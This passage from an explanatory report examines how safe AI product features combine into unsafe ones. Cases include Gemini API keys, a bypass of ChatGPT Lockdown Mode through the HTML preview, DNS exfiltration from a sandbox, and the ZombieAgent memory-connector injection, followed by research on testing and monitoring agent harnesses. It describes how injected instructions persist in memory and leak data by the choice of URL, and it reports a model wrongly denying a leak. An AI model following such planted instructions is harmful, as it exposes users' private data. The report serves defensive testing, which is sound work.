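Google's first answer was understandable, because both features worked as specified. Maps accepted public keys, and Gemini accepted keys from projects that had enabled it. The fault appears only when you consider a customer who had published a key on Google's advice. As with the parent's call screening, either feature would have passed a test against its own specification.

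The full repair took much longer. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026. On 19 June, about seven months after the first report, Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys. Google planned to stop accepting all standard keys for Gemini by September and replace them with auth keys, a new type that works only with Gemini by default.

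Separate key types for Maps and Gemini are a better fix than a warning would have been. Only the developer switching on Gemini would see the warning, and they may not know that another team published a key years earlier. With separate types, a Maps key stays public and a Gemini key is secret from the start, so nobody has to remember each key's history.

Truffle Security relays reports from a developer on Reddit who faced $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, a Canadian business owner who was billed $10,000, and a developer who said an attacker ran up a $1 million bill. These reports come from the users themselves, and thieves can also get keys in other ways, so it isn't clear how many of the losses came from this flaw. The reports describe charges rather than stolen files.

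### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT mainly limits how data can leave. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for organisations on plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. On 4 June it began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

Opening a web page can send data as well as fetch it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of each page requested and often logs it. If hidden instructions cause ChatGPT to request an address that contains the user's private information, the website's owner can read that information in the log. Loading an image can leak data in the same way, and the user may see nothing unusual in the chat.

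Lockdown Mode therefore restricts a list of features, most of which can connect to external systems. The last column of the table shows the most likely way for data to leave through each one.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Likely way out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | The address of a requested page |
| Images from the web in replies | Off | The address of a requested image |
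| Deep research and agent mode | Off | The websites they visit or act on |
| Code made in Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | The user can't approve network access | A connection made by the code |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | The address of a requested file |
| Apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode | A message or record created in another service |
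| HTML preview in code blocks | Not listed | A new window opened by the preview |

Willison approved of the design because it uses fixed rules instead of relying on an AI model to recognise attacks, since a clever attack could fool the model. He also concluded that if some users need the setting, ChatGPT without it does not robustly protect against a determined thief. OpenAI says most people do not need the setting, which may still be right if few of them attract such thieves.

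In workspaces managed by an organisation, OpenAI has decided that if one role gives an employee a capability and the Lockdown Mode role forbids it, the restriction applies. This rule avoids the uncertainty of the telephone case, where nobody had agreed whether forwarding or screening should take priority.

Apps in those workspaces are a bigger risk because Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn them all off, and administrators choose which ones remain available. OpenAI recommends against letting an app create or change anything that a malicious outsider might be able to see. It also warns that letting an app read data is not entirely safe, since sensitive data from a trusted app can leave by another route. An administrator who approves each app separately could therefore still allow a combination in which one app supplies sensitive data and another exposes it.

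### The preview that was not on the list

ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page when a code block contains HTML, so someone who asks for a simple website can see it without leaving the chat. Because the page's code could be harmful, OpenAI runs the preview in a sandbox that keeps it away from the app's data, and asks the user before the preview contacts an outside service.

The security company Check Point found that the preview could be used to bypass Lockdown Mode, as reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). ChatGPT intercepted the preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed new windows and let them run outside the sandbox. A window opened by another method could therefore send chat messages to an attacker. In the desktop app, this could happen without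 the user clicking anything.

OpenAI repaired the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point's findings became public in early November. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI made the repair on its own servers and added safeguards that disable the bypass. OpenAI's list of restricted features did not mention the HTML preview in June or in early December, which suggests that the company chose to strengthen the preview's sandbox rather than turn the preview off.

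OpenAI had considered a similar case, since Lockdown Mode blocks network access for code made in Canvas. OpenAI may have left the HTML preview out of this restriction because the sandbox was already supposed to stop unapproved connections. Lockdown Mode then depended on that sandbox having no gaps. Nikon similarly left out multiple exposures when it restricted edited pictures.

OpenAI can keep web browsing safe by answering from stored pages, so that no live request leaves its network. But a preview opens in the user's app or browser, which has its own internet connection, so a block inside OpenAI's network would not stop it.

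As with Grok's kids mode, a list of permitted features would be safer for Lockdown Mode than a list of blocked ones. OpenAI already disables some features when it can't firmly guarantee that data is safe. A permitted list would also block harmless features until someone had checked them, but people who choose Lockdown Mode have already accepted fewer functions. The list would not help if the check itself was faulty. If OpenAI had examined the preview and trusted its sandbox, the preview would have been on the permitted list with the same flaw.

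A week before Check Point's disclosure, a company called Parameter Labs described another serious flaw in the HTML preview. An attacker could publish a malicious conversation with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature, and a person who opened the link and clicked the preview could lose control of their account, because code in the conversation ran with the victim's own access to ChatGPT. Sharing was safe when shared chats were only text, but the preview let people share working programs.

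Code sandboxes can also leak data through an overlooked channel. ChatGPT's data analysis tool blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed the look-ups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed in March that these look-ups could carry private data out. The model operated as if the sandbox could not send data out, so it gave no warning, and in one demonstration its output denied that a patient's details had been sent anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

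In September 2026, Check Point Research published a further finding, about data leaking between users' accounts through ChatGPT's sandbox. Blocking internet connections may not prevent such a leak, because the unauthorised recipient can be another customer of the same service.

Users with personal accounts can turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat, and the mode does not change memory. ChatGPT might therefore remember something from a protected chat and use it in an unprotected one, a possibility worth testing. OpenAI's help page describes no rule to prevent this, although administrators can control memory separately in managed workspaces. Someone who uses Lockdown Mode only for sensitive conversations would probably expect what they said there to stay protected.

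### Why connectors and memory were safe in only one order

OpenAI had tried to keep connectors and memory apart. If an instruction in a stranger's email could get into memory, a single malicious message could influence every conversation that followed.

*ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026 by the security company Radware, describes two rules that guarded against this. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after it had used a connector, and it could not open web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector.

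The rule protected memory from content that a connector had just brought in, but existing memories could still affect how ChatGPT used connectors. This was risky mainly because ChatGPT could change its memory on instructions from a file the user had shared, not only from the user, and sharing a file did not trigger the rule. A malicious file could therefore leave an instruction in memory that could lead ChatGPT to access the user's mailbox in a later chat.

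No single chat contained the forbidden sequence. In the first chat, information passed from a file to memory, and in the second, it passed from memory to a connector. A rule applied to one chat at a time can't detect this route, because memory is meant to connect separate chats. The second rule didn't close the gap either, because it covered only web addresses stored in memory, and the instruction in memory could direct ChatGPT to an email that contained the addresses.

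The user had to share the file only once. After that, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat, so the leak continued. Radware also showed that the attack could collect email addresses from the inbox and use them to reach more people.

If the rule had worked in both directions, reading memory would have blocked connectors for the rest of the chat. Memory is on by default, so many people could hardly have used connectors. This may be why OpenAI restricted only one order. A narrower fix would record where each memory came from and prevent memories based on outside files from directing a connector, which is a form of information flow control.

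### What OpenAI changed after ZombieAgent

In an earlier attack by Radware, called ShadowLeak, a malicious email made ChatGPT's deep research agent add private data to the end of a web address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter the addresses it received.

ZombieAgent got around this rule by conveying information through the choice of address. ChatGPT opened each address unchanged, but an attacker who could see which ones it opened could work out the data, much as a friend can learn your answer from knocks on a door if you have agreed that one means yes and two mean no. The rule didn't prevent this because it checked each address separately.

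Radware reported the vulnerabilities on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Neither Radware's report nor SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains the fix, so it is unclear whether OpenAI now blocks the use of memory and connectors together in either order, or only closed the route by which data left.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter rule for web addresses. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate index of the public web already contains that exact address. The program that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different website or shows the user a warning.

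OpenAI decided not to rely on a list of trusted websites. Many reputable sites can redirect visitors, so an attacker could use a trusted address that leads to a different site. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them.

The new rule would probably have stopped addresses that an attacker created for ZombieAgent, since the index would be unlikely to contain them. But OpenAI's post does not mention the attack, so it may not describe the December repair. The rule also covers only data that leaves through an address. Radware showed that an attacker could alter a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. That can hurt someone even if no data leaves, so a company also has to control what can enter memory.

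### Who found the flaws, and whether anyone used them

Most of these findings come from security vendors, which benefit when customers worry about AI. The Copilot failure is an exception, because Microsoft's customers reported it.

| Case | Found by | Confirmation | Losses reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot labels | Microsoft's customers | Microsoft's advisory | No outsider known to have received an email |
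| Google keys | Truffle Security | Google reclassified it as a bug | Large bills, by users' own accounts |
| Lockdown Mode bypass | Check Point | OpenAI repaired it | No theft documented |
| Code sandbox leak | Check Point, and OpenAI independently | OpenAI confirmed it | No theft documented |
| ZombieAgent | Radware | The bug-report platform Bugcrowd reproduced it, and OpenAI repaired it | No theft documented |

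The suppliers' responses are good evidence that the flaws were real, but weaker evidence of how often an attack would have succeeded against ordinary users. Radware told OpenAI that one version of its attack worked 100% of the time, but its researchers had designed both the attack and the test. A real attacker would also have needed a victim who had connected a mailbox and then asked ChatGPT to do something with it.

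The absence of documented thefts is only weak reassurance. Radware points out that the ZombieAgent attack happened entirely on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and the employer's network would have had no record of it. OpenAI is much better placed to look for past thefts, because its servers sent the requests to the attackers' addresses. Even OpenAI's records might be incomplete for the Lockdown Mode bypass, since the preview's new window could connect from the user's own device.

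## How often parts that are safe alone fail together

The cases so far can't show how often features defeat safeguards, because people publish the failures they find and rarely report the combinations that worked. To measure the rate, researchers have to choose the combinations first and then count how many fail.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, did this with an AI agent that updates itself. The agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software that determines what the model can read, remember and do. As the agent gains experience, it stores new memories, revises its prompts, saves reusable procedures called skills, and adds tools. The team generated these updates with published self-improvement methods, and no attacker tampered with the updates.

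### Four runs for each pair of updates

For each test, the team took a user's request and two updates to different parts of the harness, such as a memory and a tool. It ran the request with neither update, with each update alone and with both. A pair counted only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and could still do its job with each update alone. The pair failed if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of the run showed that the combination caused the violation.

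In the paper's example, an agent follows a rule that anyone in an authorised group may use the bank accounts the agent knows about. One update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and one update to its memory adds an account called BoA.

| Configuration | Is Bob authorised? | Does the agent know about BoA? | Can Bob use BoA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither update | No | No | No |
| Prompt update only | Yes | No | No |
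| Memory update only | No | Yes | No |
| Both updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who reviews each update separately will probably approve both, because the danger comes from the older rule, which neither update mentions. As with the forwarded telephone call, whether the result is wrong also depends on what people intended. If whoever authorised Bob wanted him to use every future account, the last row is the right result.

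### From 1.5% to 18% of pairs

The team used three public sets of safety tests for agents.

| Test set | Pairs tried | Pairs that counted | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The rates differ so much partly because the team built the tests differently. On AgentDojo, the team used 60 versions of one banking request, in which a user asks the agent to calculate a refund. Every pair included the same new tool and either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates. The 22 failures are so closely related that a different tool might have produced none or many more.

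The Agent-SafetyBench rate is based on only 11 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 48%. Agent Security Bench is the most varied of the three, with 47 ordinary tasks for ten specialised agents in fields such as finance and medicine. Each agent also received one powerful tool, such as a control for shutting down a system, that it was not authorised to use for its tasks.

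The failure rates also depend on which pairs are counted. On AgentDojo, the team excluded three quarters of the pairs because the agent was already unsafe or unhelpful before the updates were combined. As a share of all pairs tried, the failures were 3.7%, 1.1% and 1.4%, which are much closer together.

Some failures appeared only when three updates were combined, so testing every pair would have missed them. To find these, the team ran all eight configurations of each trio and counted a trio only if the agent was safe and useful in the seven with fewer than three updates. It found failures in 15 of 138 trios on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%).

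Every test used Qwen3-32B, so the results may not hold for other models. Zhang and colleagues also say they were not trying to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems.

### How a random failure can look like an interaction

A model can respond differently to the same request, and the paper reports no repeated runs. If an agent broke a safety rule in 5% of its runs regardless of which updates were on, many pairs of updates would pass the first three runs, and 5% of those would fail the fourth. The measured interaction rate would then be 5% even though no interactions exist. A random failure rate of 1.5% could account for the whole result on Agent Security Bench.

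The team reduced this risk by checking tool calls and other records for evidence that the combination caused the violation. This makes it unlikely that all the failures were random, but an update can appear in the record of a failed run even if the run would have failed without it. Chance can also hide real interactions. If a pair causes a violation in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it.

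A wrong verdict in any of the four runs can also make an interaction appear where there is none, or hide a real one. Agent-SafetyBench uses an AI model to judge safety, and *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that such judges often miss unsafe behaviour that is implied rather than openly acknowledged.

Running each configuration many times would separate interactions from chance. With v for the share of runs that are unsafe, and a 1 or 0 for whether each update is on, the size of the interaction is:

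I = v₁₁ − v₁₀ − v₀₁ + v₀₀

If 5% of runs are unsafe in every configuration, the interaction I is zero. If 5% are unsafe with neither update or only one, and 40% with both, I is 35 percentage points. I is also zero when the risks of the two updates merely add up, as when an agent is never unsafe without the updates, unsafe in 10% of runs with either one alone and unsafe in 20% with both. Running each configuration only once could easily make this look like an interaction.

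*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) applies the same calculation to task success. The agent could learn facts, skills or both from its own work. Out of 600 attempts in each condition, it succeeded 358 times with neither kind of learning, 362 with facts only, 343 with skills only and 379 with both. Learning skills lowered the success rate when the agent learned no facts and raised it when it did, an interaction of 5.3 percentage points.

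Repeating closely related tests doesn't make them independent. *AgentS4D* (2026) compares 20 combinations of model and harness using 328 cases based on only 76 tasks. To calculate its uncertainty, it resamples whole tasks instead of treating every case as independent. The AgentDojo experiment has too few kinds of task for this method to be useful.

### Checking only the interactions that an action activates

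Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that records which memories, prompts, skills and tools may affect one another. When the agent accepts an update, the monitor looks at related entries and proposes new combinations, and a smaller model discards the implausible ones. The record can link three or more parts directly, so it can represent dangers that don't arise from any pair alone.

While the agent works, the monitor tracks which parts each action uses. If an action brings together every part of a recorded combination, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe. In the bank example, the monitor would check a request that used both Bob's authorisation and the BoA account, but not one that used only Bob's authorisation.

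The team compared its monitor with a check on every action and with two earlier methods that test updates before the agent keeps them.

| Method | Failures left on AgentDojo | On Agent-SafetyBench | On Agent Security Bench | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 | None |
| Test selected updates (HarnessLens) | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 |
| Retest the whole harness (SHE) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 |
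| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 81–140 |
| Check recorded combinations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 |

With the monitor, 3 of the 43 failures remained, affecting at most 1.27% of the eligible pairs in any test set. The monitor checked between 20.1% and 33.6% of actions, depending on the test set, so it was much faster than checking every action.

A company would probably get worse results, because the monitor in the tests judged actions by the same safety criteria used for scoring, and a real product has no such answer key. The monitor also can't check a combination that is missing from its record.

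The monitor's effect on usefulness is also unclear. In every eligible pair, the agent had remained useful with each update alone. With both updates and the monitor, it completed only 55–63% of the tasks. The paper gives no success rate for both updates without a monitor, so the loss could be due to the combination of updates, the monitor or chance.

### The smallest case in which safe parts make an unsafe whole

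Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that checking parts separately can't guarantee that the combined system is safe when some results need two capabilities at once. In the paper, a capability is anything a system can do or has available, and rules define which capabilities lead to others. A set of capabilities is safe if it contains nothing forbidden and the rules don't let it reach anything forbidden.

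The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. Its only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together lead to f.

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two sets are safe separately but unsafe when combined. In the bank example, u₁ is Bob's authorisation, u₂ is the stored account and f is Bob's access to the account.

The proof depends on the rule requiring both capabilities. If every rule required only one, you could trace anything forbidden back to a single starting capability, and the part with that capability would have failed its own check.

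Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, since logicians and security researchers already knew of similar cases. The paper's contribution is to apply it to AI systems assembled from separate capabilities. Passing tests on each component therefore doesn't prove that a real product is safe as a whole. The theorem doesn't give a failure rate or imply that most combinations are dangerous.

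If a company had a complete list of capabilities and rules, a program could quickly work out everything a given combination leads to, but that list is hard to write. For example, Google would have needed a rule stating that a published Maps key and an active Gemini interface together let strangers read files. Its first reply to the report of that flaw suggests it hadn't considered the combination a fault.

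The paper goes too far when it says that better component design cannot fix the problem. In the three-capability example, a company could ban u₁ from every component. No combination would then reach f, but the company would also lose the harmless uses of u₁. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode similarly restricts the features that can send data out.

The model leaves out some things that matter in AI products. In the model, a capability is either present or absent, but a trained refusal works only some of the time. The order of capabilities also makes no difference in the model, but in ChatGPT it mattered whether the assistant used memory before or after a connector. Finally, adding a capability never makes the modeled system safer, but adding a filter to a real product often does.

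Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public collections and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. Many of these steps are presumably as ordinary as the one in the paper's example, where a travel assistant needs flight prices, hotel prices and the customer's profile to find the best deal. The figure shows that the kind of rule behind the theorem is common, but it doesn't measure how often such a rule leads to harm.

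### Studies that found few interactions

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public collection of add-ons for AI agents. Their software looked for ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. It found none of these combinations in 651 of the skills when it checked each one alone, but it flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs that those skills can form.

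Most of the flags were false alarms. The software searched for patterns in code and descriptions, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" could count as access to secret keys. After a person reviewed 200 flags, the team estimated that 18.2% of all flags were real risks, which suggests that about 4% of the pairs were risky. The 4% estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two AI models first, and it assumes that a pair's flags are either all right or all wrong.

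A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, but harm occurs only if the model acts. The team therefore gave six models the same harmful request and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials without any skills, 11 of 18 with a risky pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. Compliance without skills was already too high to rise much, so comparing the two pairs is more informative, and that comparison shows no sign that the risky pair made models more willing. The models had no working tools, so the test can't show whether the risky pair would have made the harm easier to carry out.

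*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models alone and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through a task in several steps. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same questions about sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the scaffold's effect came from the test's multiple-choice format, because the scaffold often removed the answer options when it split a question. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

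*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) suggests that interactions can vary widely in size. The experiment varied properties of a task, such as its depth and the kind of feedback the agent received, and measured success instead of safety. In one family of tasks, 43 of 48 interactions between two properties were no larger than 4 percentage points. The other five ranged from 48 to 98 points. If safety interactions follow a similar pattern, a company that tests a few combinations of features will probably find nothing, even if a serious failure exists.

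*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills that an agent had written for itself. Each skill had passed checks on its own. When the team removed a further check that tested the skills together, the agent's success rate fell from 72% to 64%. The difference is about four tasks out of 50, so chance could explain much of it. Like the previous experiment, this one measured performance, not safety.

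### Why commercial products have no public rate

No AI company appears to have published how often features that are safe alone become unsafe together in its product. Published safety scores usually don't measure this. Gringras notes that the benchmarks of bias, truthfulness and similar traits in model cards, the reports companies publish about their models, come from direct requests to the model. These scores leave out the memory, connectors and editing tools that a product adds to the model.

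Outside researchers can't easily measure how often safe parts fail together. The four-run design requires switching each feature on and off while keeping everything else the same. A ChatGPT user can turn off memory, but not the content filters or the latest change to the model. The supplier can also update the product between runs, so a researcher could mistake the effect of an update for an interaction between features.

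Testers tend to change one thing at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for most evaluations of coding agents, with combinations tested only when the budget allows. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, observe that many safety tests examine one boundary, such as the one between an agent and its tools, while real failures cross several.

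Researchers also count different things. *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, measures the share of runs in which a series of harmless-looking actions causes harm. That could happen with a single feature, so the result is not comparable with the share of feature pairs that fail together. Users could not work out their own risk even from that share, because some pairs run together millions of times a day and others almost never.

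## Testing combinations of features before launch

The company that makes an AI product can test how its features combine before customers get a new one. An audit of this kind can borrow methods from software testing and telephony. It has five steps:

1. List the product's features and every entrance through which people reach them.
2. List the safeguards, and write for each one a property that a test can check.
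3. Fill in a coverage table that marks each safeguard as "applies", "does not apply" or "unknown" for each feature.
4. Test the doubtful cells, then combinations of features.
5. Repeat the work whenever either list changes.

The maker of a hypothetical AI assistant wants to add an image eraser. The assistant already has eight safeguards and eleven features: web search, file upload, a mailbox connector, memory, code execution, image generation, voice, web page previews, shared links to conversations, file export and scheduled tasks.

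### Listing entrances and writing testable properties

An entrance is a way into the product, such as the website, the phone app or the programming interface. Entrances belong on the list because a company may restrict a feature at one and forget to restrict it at another, as happened in the Grok case. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 incidents, concludes that what users can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on both the model and the product's setup. Testing the model alone would therefore leave much of the table empty.

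*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) divides a language-model feature into three layers, which are useful places to look for safeguards. One layer contains the filters and policy checks, and another assembles the prompt and retrieves documents. The third is the user interface, which is easy to overlook but includes the explanations and logs that people rely on when something goes wrong.

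As with call screening, each property should describe the outcome that people care about, not what one feature does.

| Safeguard | Property to test |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The assistant neither explains nor carries out any fraud in a fixed set of requests |
| Input filter | A planted forbidden phrase never reaches the model, whichever feature brings it in |
| Output filter | A planted forbidden phrase never reaches the user as text, picture or sound |
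| Visible mark | Every picture with AI-made parts carries the mark when it leaves the product |
| Confidential label | No content from a labelled email reaches the model |
| Sandbox | Code run by the assistant never contacts an outside test server |
| Teenage setting | A teenager's account can't open adult content at any entrance |
| Deletion | A fact that the user has deleted never appears in a later answer |

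Outsiders often can't test published safety claims this way. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) found 56 safety claims in the reports that accompanied Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Someone with access only to the model could test 29 of them by sending prompts, and the public test set used in the study tested just 17. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't reproduce, though the developers could check many of those.

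### Filling in the cells

The invented assistant's table has 12 × 8 = 96 cells. If the company fills in a separate table for each of three entrances, it has 288. This is part of the table for the phone app before any testing:

| Feature | Visible mark | Output filter | Confidential label | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | Applies | Applies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Image eraser | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply: reads only the open picture | Does not apply: uses no memory |
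| Mailbox connector | Does not apply: makes no pictures | Applies | Applies | Unknown |
| Voice | Does not apply: makes no pictures | Unknown | Applies | Applies |
| Shared links | Unknown | Applies | Unknown | Unknown |

Each "does not apply" needs a reason, because it can mean either that the safeguard is irrelevant or that there is a serious gap. A picture stamp is irrelevant to a voice feature. But if the output filter doesn't apply to voice because it reads only text, the assistant can say a phrase aloud that the filter would block on screen.

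"Unknown" is often the most useful entry because it can reveal an interaction that nobody has checked. For example, the person responsible for shared links may never have considered whether a page shared last month still shows a fact that the user deleted yesterday. Someone can find out in a few minutes by sharing a conversation that contains a fact, deleting the fact and opening the link.

The eraser adds eight cells. To test the one for the visible mark, someone generates a picture, erases the corner that contains the mark, saves the picture and checks whether the mark is still there. If it is gone, the company could reapply it whenever a picture leaves the product, which would also cover editing tools added later. That fix changes file export and shared links, so their cells for the visible mark need retesting.

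### Two published coverage tables

Anthropic and OpenAI offer some business customers zero data retention, which means the company does not store their prompts or the model's answers once it has replied. This covers only some features, and both companies publish tables showing which ones.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives each feature of its programming interface one of three values: "Yes", "Yes (qualified)" or "No". A second column covers HIPAA, the US law on health information. These rows describe the position in early December 2026:

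| Feature | Zero data retention | Health information |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, older versions | Yes | Yes |
| Web search, versions dated 9 February 2026 or later, default settings | No | No |
| Web fetch, older versions | Yes | No |
| Code execution | No | No |
| Structured outputs | Yes (qualified) | Yes |
| Memory tool | Yes | Yes |

The two rows for web search show a feature interaction. Newer versions of the search tool use dynamic filtering, which relies on code execution, and Anthropic keeps data from code execution for up to 30 days. A developer who upgrades the tool without changing its settings therefore loses zero retention for that data, but can restore it by turning dynamic filtering off. The audit has to count a new version of an old feature as a change to the list.

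"Yes (qualified)" means that Anthropic doesn't store the conversation but briefly keeps some other data. With structured outputs, where the developer specifies the format of the answer, Anthropic keeps that specification for up to 24 hours after its last use. It warns customers not to put patients' details in the specification.

The two safeguards also handle uncovered features differently. For customers with the health arrangement, Anthropic's software generally rejects the request and names the feature responsible, though a few tools are exceptions, including the one for operating a browser. Under zero retention, most requests go through, and Anthropic stores the data according to the feature's ordinary rules. A successful request therefore doesn't show that the feature is covered, and a developer who hasn't read the table gets no warning.

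Even a "Yes" in the table can depend on conditions the table doesn't list. Several of Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention, so the older zero-retention arrangement normally excludes them whatever features the developer uses. Anthropic may also keep content for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it. Another table on Anthropic's support site is better on the first problem because it has a separate row for each combination of product, access method and retention setting.

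OpenAI's *Your data* lists the endpoints of the company's programming interface, which are the addresses to which programs send particular kinds of request. As of November 2026, endpoints marked "No" could still store data for customers who had switched on zero retention. OpenAI removes the conflict in one case. When zero retention is on, the two main endpoints for generating answers ignore a program's request to store an answer.

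Developers can restrict OpenAI's web search tool to stored pages, but the preview versions of the tool ignore that setting and use the live internet. The setting remains in the developer's code, so a reviewer could easily assume it still works.

An endpoint covered by one safeguard may also not be covered by another. OpenAI's January list, *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* (2026), includes endpoints for assistants and document stores that the November table excludes from zero retention. A hospital could properly use these endpoints for patients' data while OpenAI stores that data.

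Zero retention can weaken another safeguard. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety checks compatible with zero retention evaluate each interaction separately, but some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. In August, OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect those risks while keeping zero retention.

No comparable table appears to be public for trained refusals, marks of origin or age limits. Microsoft's list of tools that support its filters is close to such a table for one kind of safeguard, and OpenAI's list of features restricted by Lockdown Mode would be a single column of one. Retention is probably easier to tabulate because customers sign contracts about it and the answer is usually yes or no, while an accurate table for refusals would need a measured rate in every cell.

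### Seven configurations instead of 4,096

A table of single features can't reveal every failure that needs two features at once. With twelve features that are each on or off, the numbers are:

Pairs of features: 12 × 11 / 2 = 66

Possible configurations: 2¹² = 4,096

Testing all 4,096 would be expensive, but one configuration tests many pairs together. A covering array uses this to include every setting of every pair (both on, both off, and each on without the other) in a small set of configurations. For on/off features, N configurations are enough for at most k features, where:

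k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Six configurations can handle C(5, 3) = 10 features and seven can handle C(6, 4) = 15, so the invented assistant needs seven:

| Configuration | Features switched off |
|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve |
| 2 | Web search, file upload, mailbox connector, memory |
| 3 | Code execution, image generation, image eraser, voice |
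| 4 | Web search, code execution, page previews, shared links |
| 5 | File upload, image generation, file export, scheduled tasks |
| 6 | Mailbox connector, image eraser, page previews, file export |
| 7 | Memory, voice, shared links, scheduled tasks |

Every feature is off in the first row, which covers the case where both features in a pair are off. In the remaining rows, each feature is off exactly twice, and no two features are off in the same two rows. Any two features are therefore on together in at least two configurations, and each is on at least once without the other.

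Tools such as ACTS and PICT generate these arrays (*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2026). A usable array has to leave out combinations the product doesn't allow, which can change the number of configurations.

### How many runs each configuration needs

A language model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%:

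n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1%, n is 299, or about 300. Testing eight safeguards in seven configurations then takes:

7 × 8 × 300 = 16,800 runs

All 4,096 configurations would take more than 9.8 million. Many customers will use the product with every feature on, but none of the seven configurations covers that case, so the company should add it, bringing the total to 19,200.

Some safeguards need far fewer runs, because whether the software stamps a picture or sends a tool's result through a filter usually doesn't depend on chance. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how developers can replace the model's replies with fixed ones so that a test gives the same result each time. If five of the eight safeguards need only one run in each configuration, testing all seven configurations takes 6,335 runs instead of 16,800. Fixed replies can't test a trained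 refusal, though, because they bypass the model.

The 300 runs should also use different requests. In one test by Moshood and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for racial slurs but answered a slightly altered version in all five runs. Repeating the original wording 300 times could have missed this failure.

Automatic judging makes thousands of runs practical, but people need to check the results. When the same team tried 1,836 altered prompts on both models, the software flagged 312 cases in which a refusal seemed to have turned into compliance. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. A company that relied on the software's results without checking them could spend weeks repairing safeguards that had worked.

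Tests that find no failures can still miss rare ones. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, but a feature that people use a million times a day could still fail nearly 10,000 of those times. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

When a configuration fails, testers can't tell from the array which features caused the failure, because up to eight were on. They can switch the features off one at a time until the failure disappears, then confirm the suspected pair with the four configurations that Zhang and colleagues used.

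### How many conditions real faults needed

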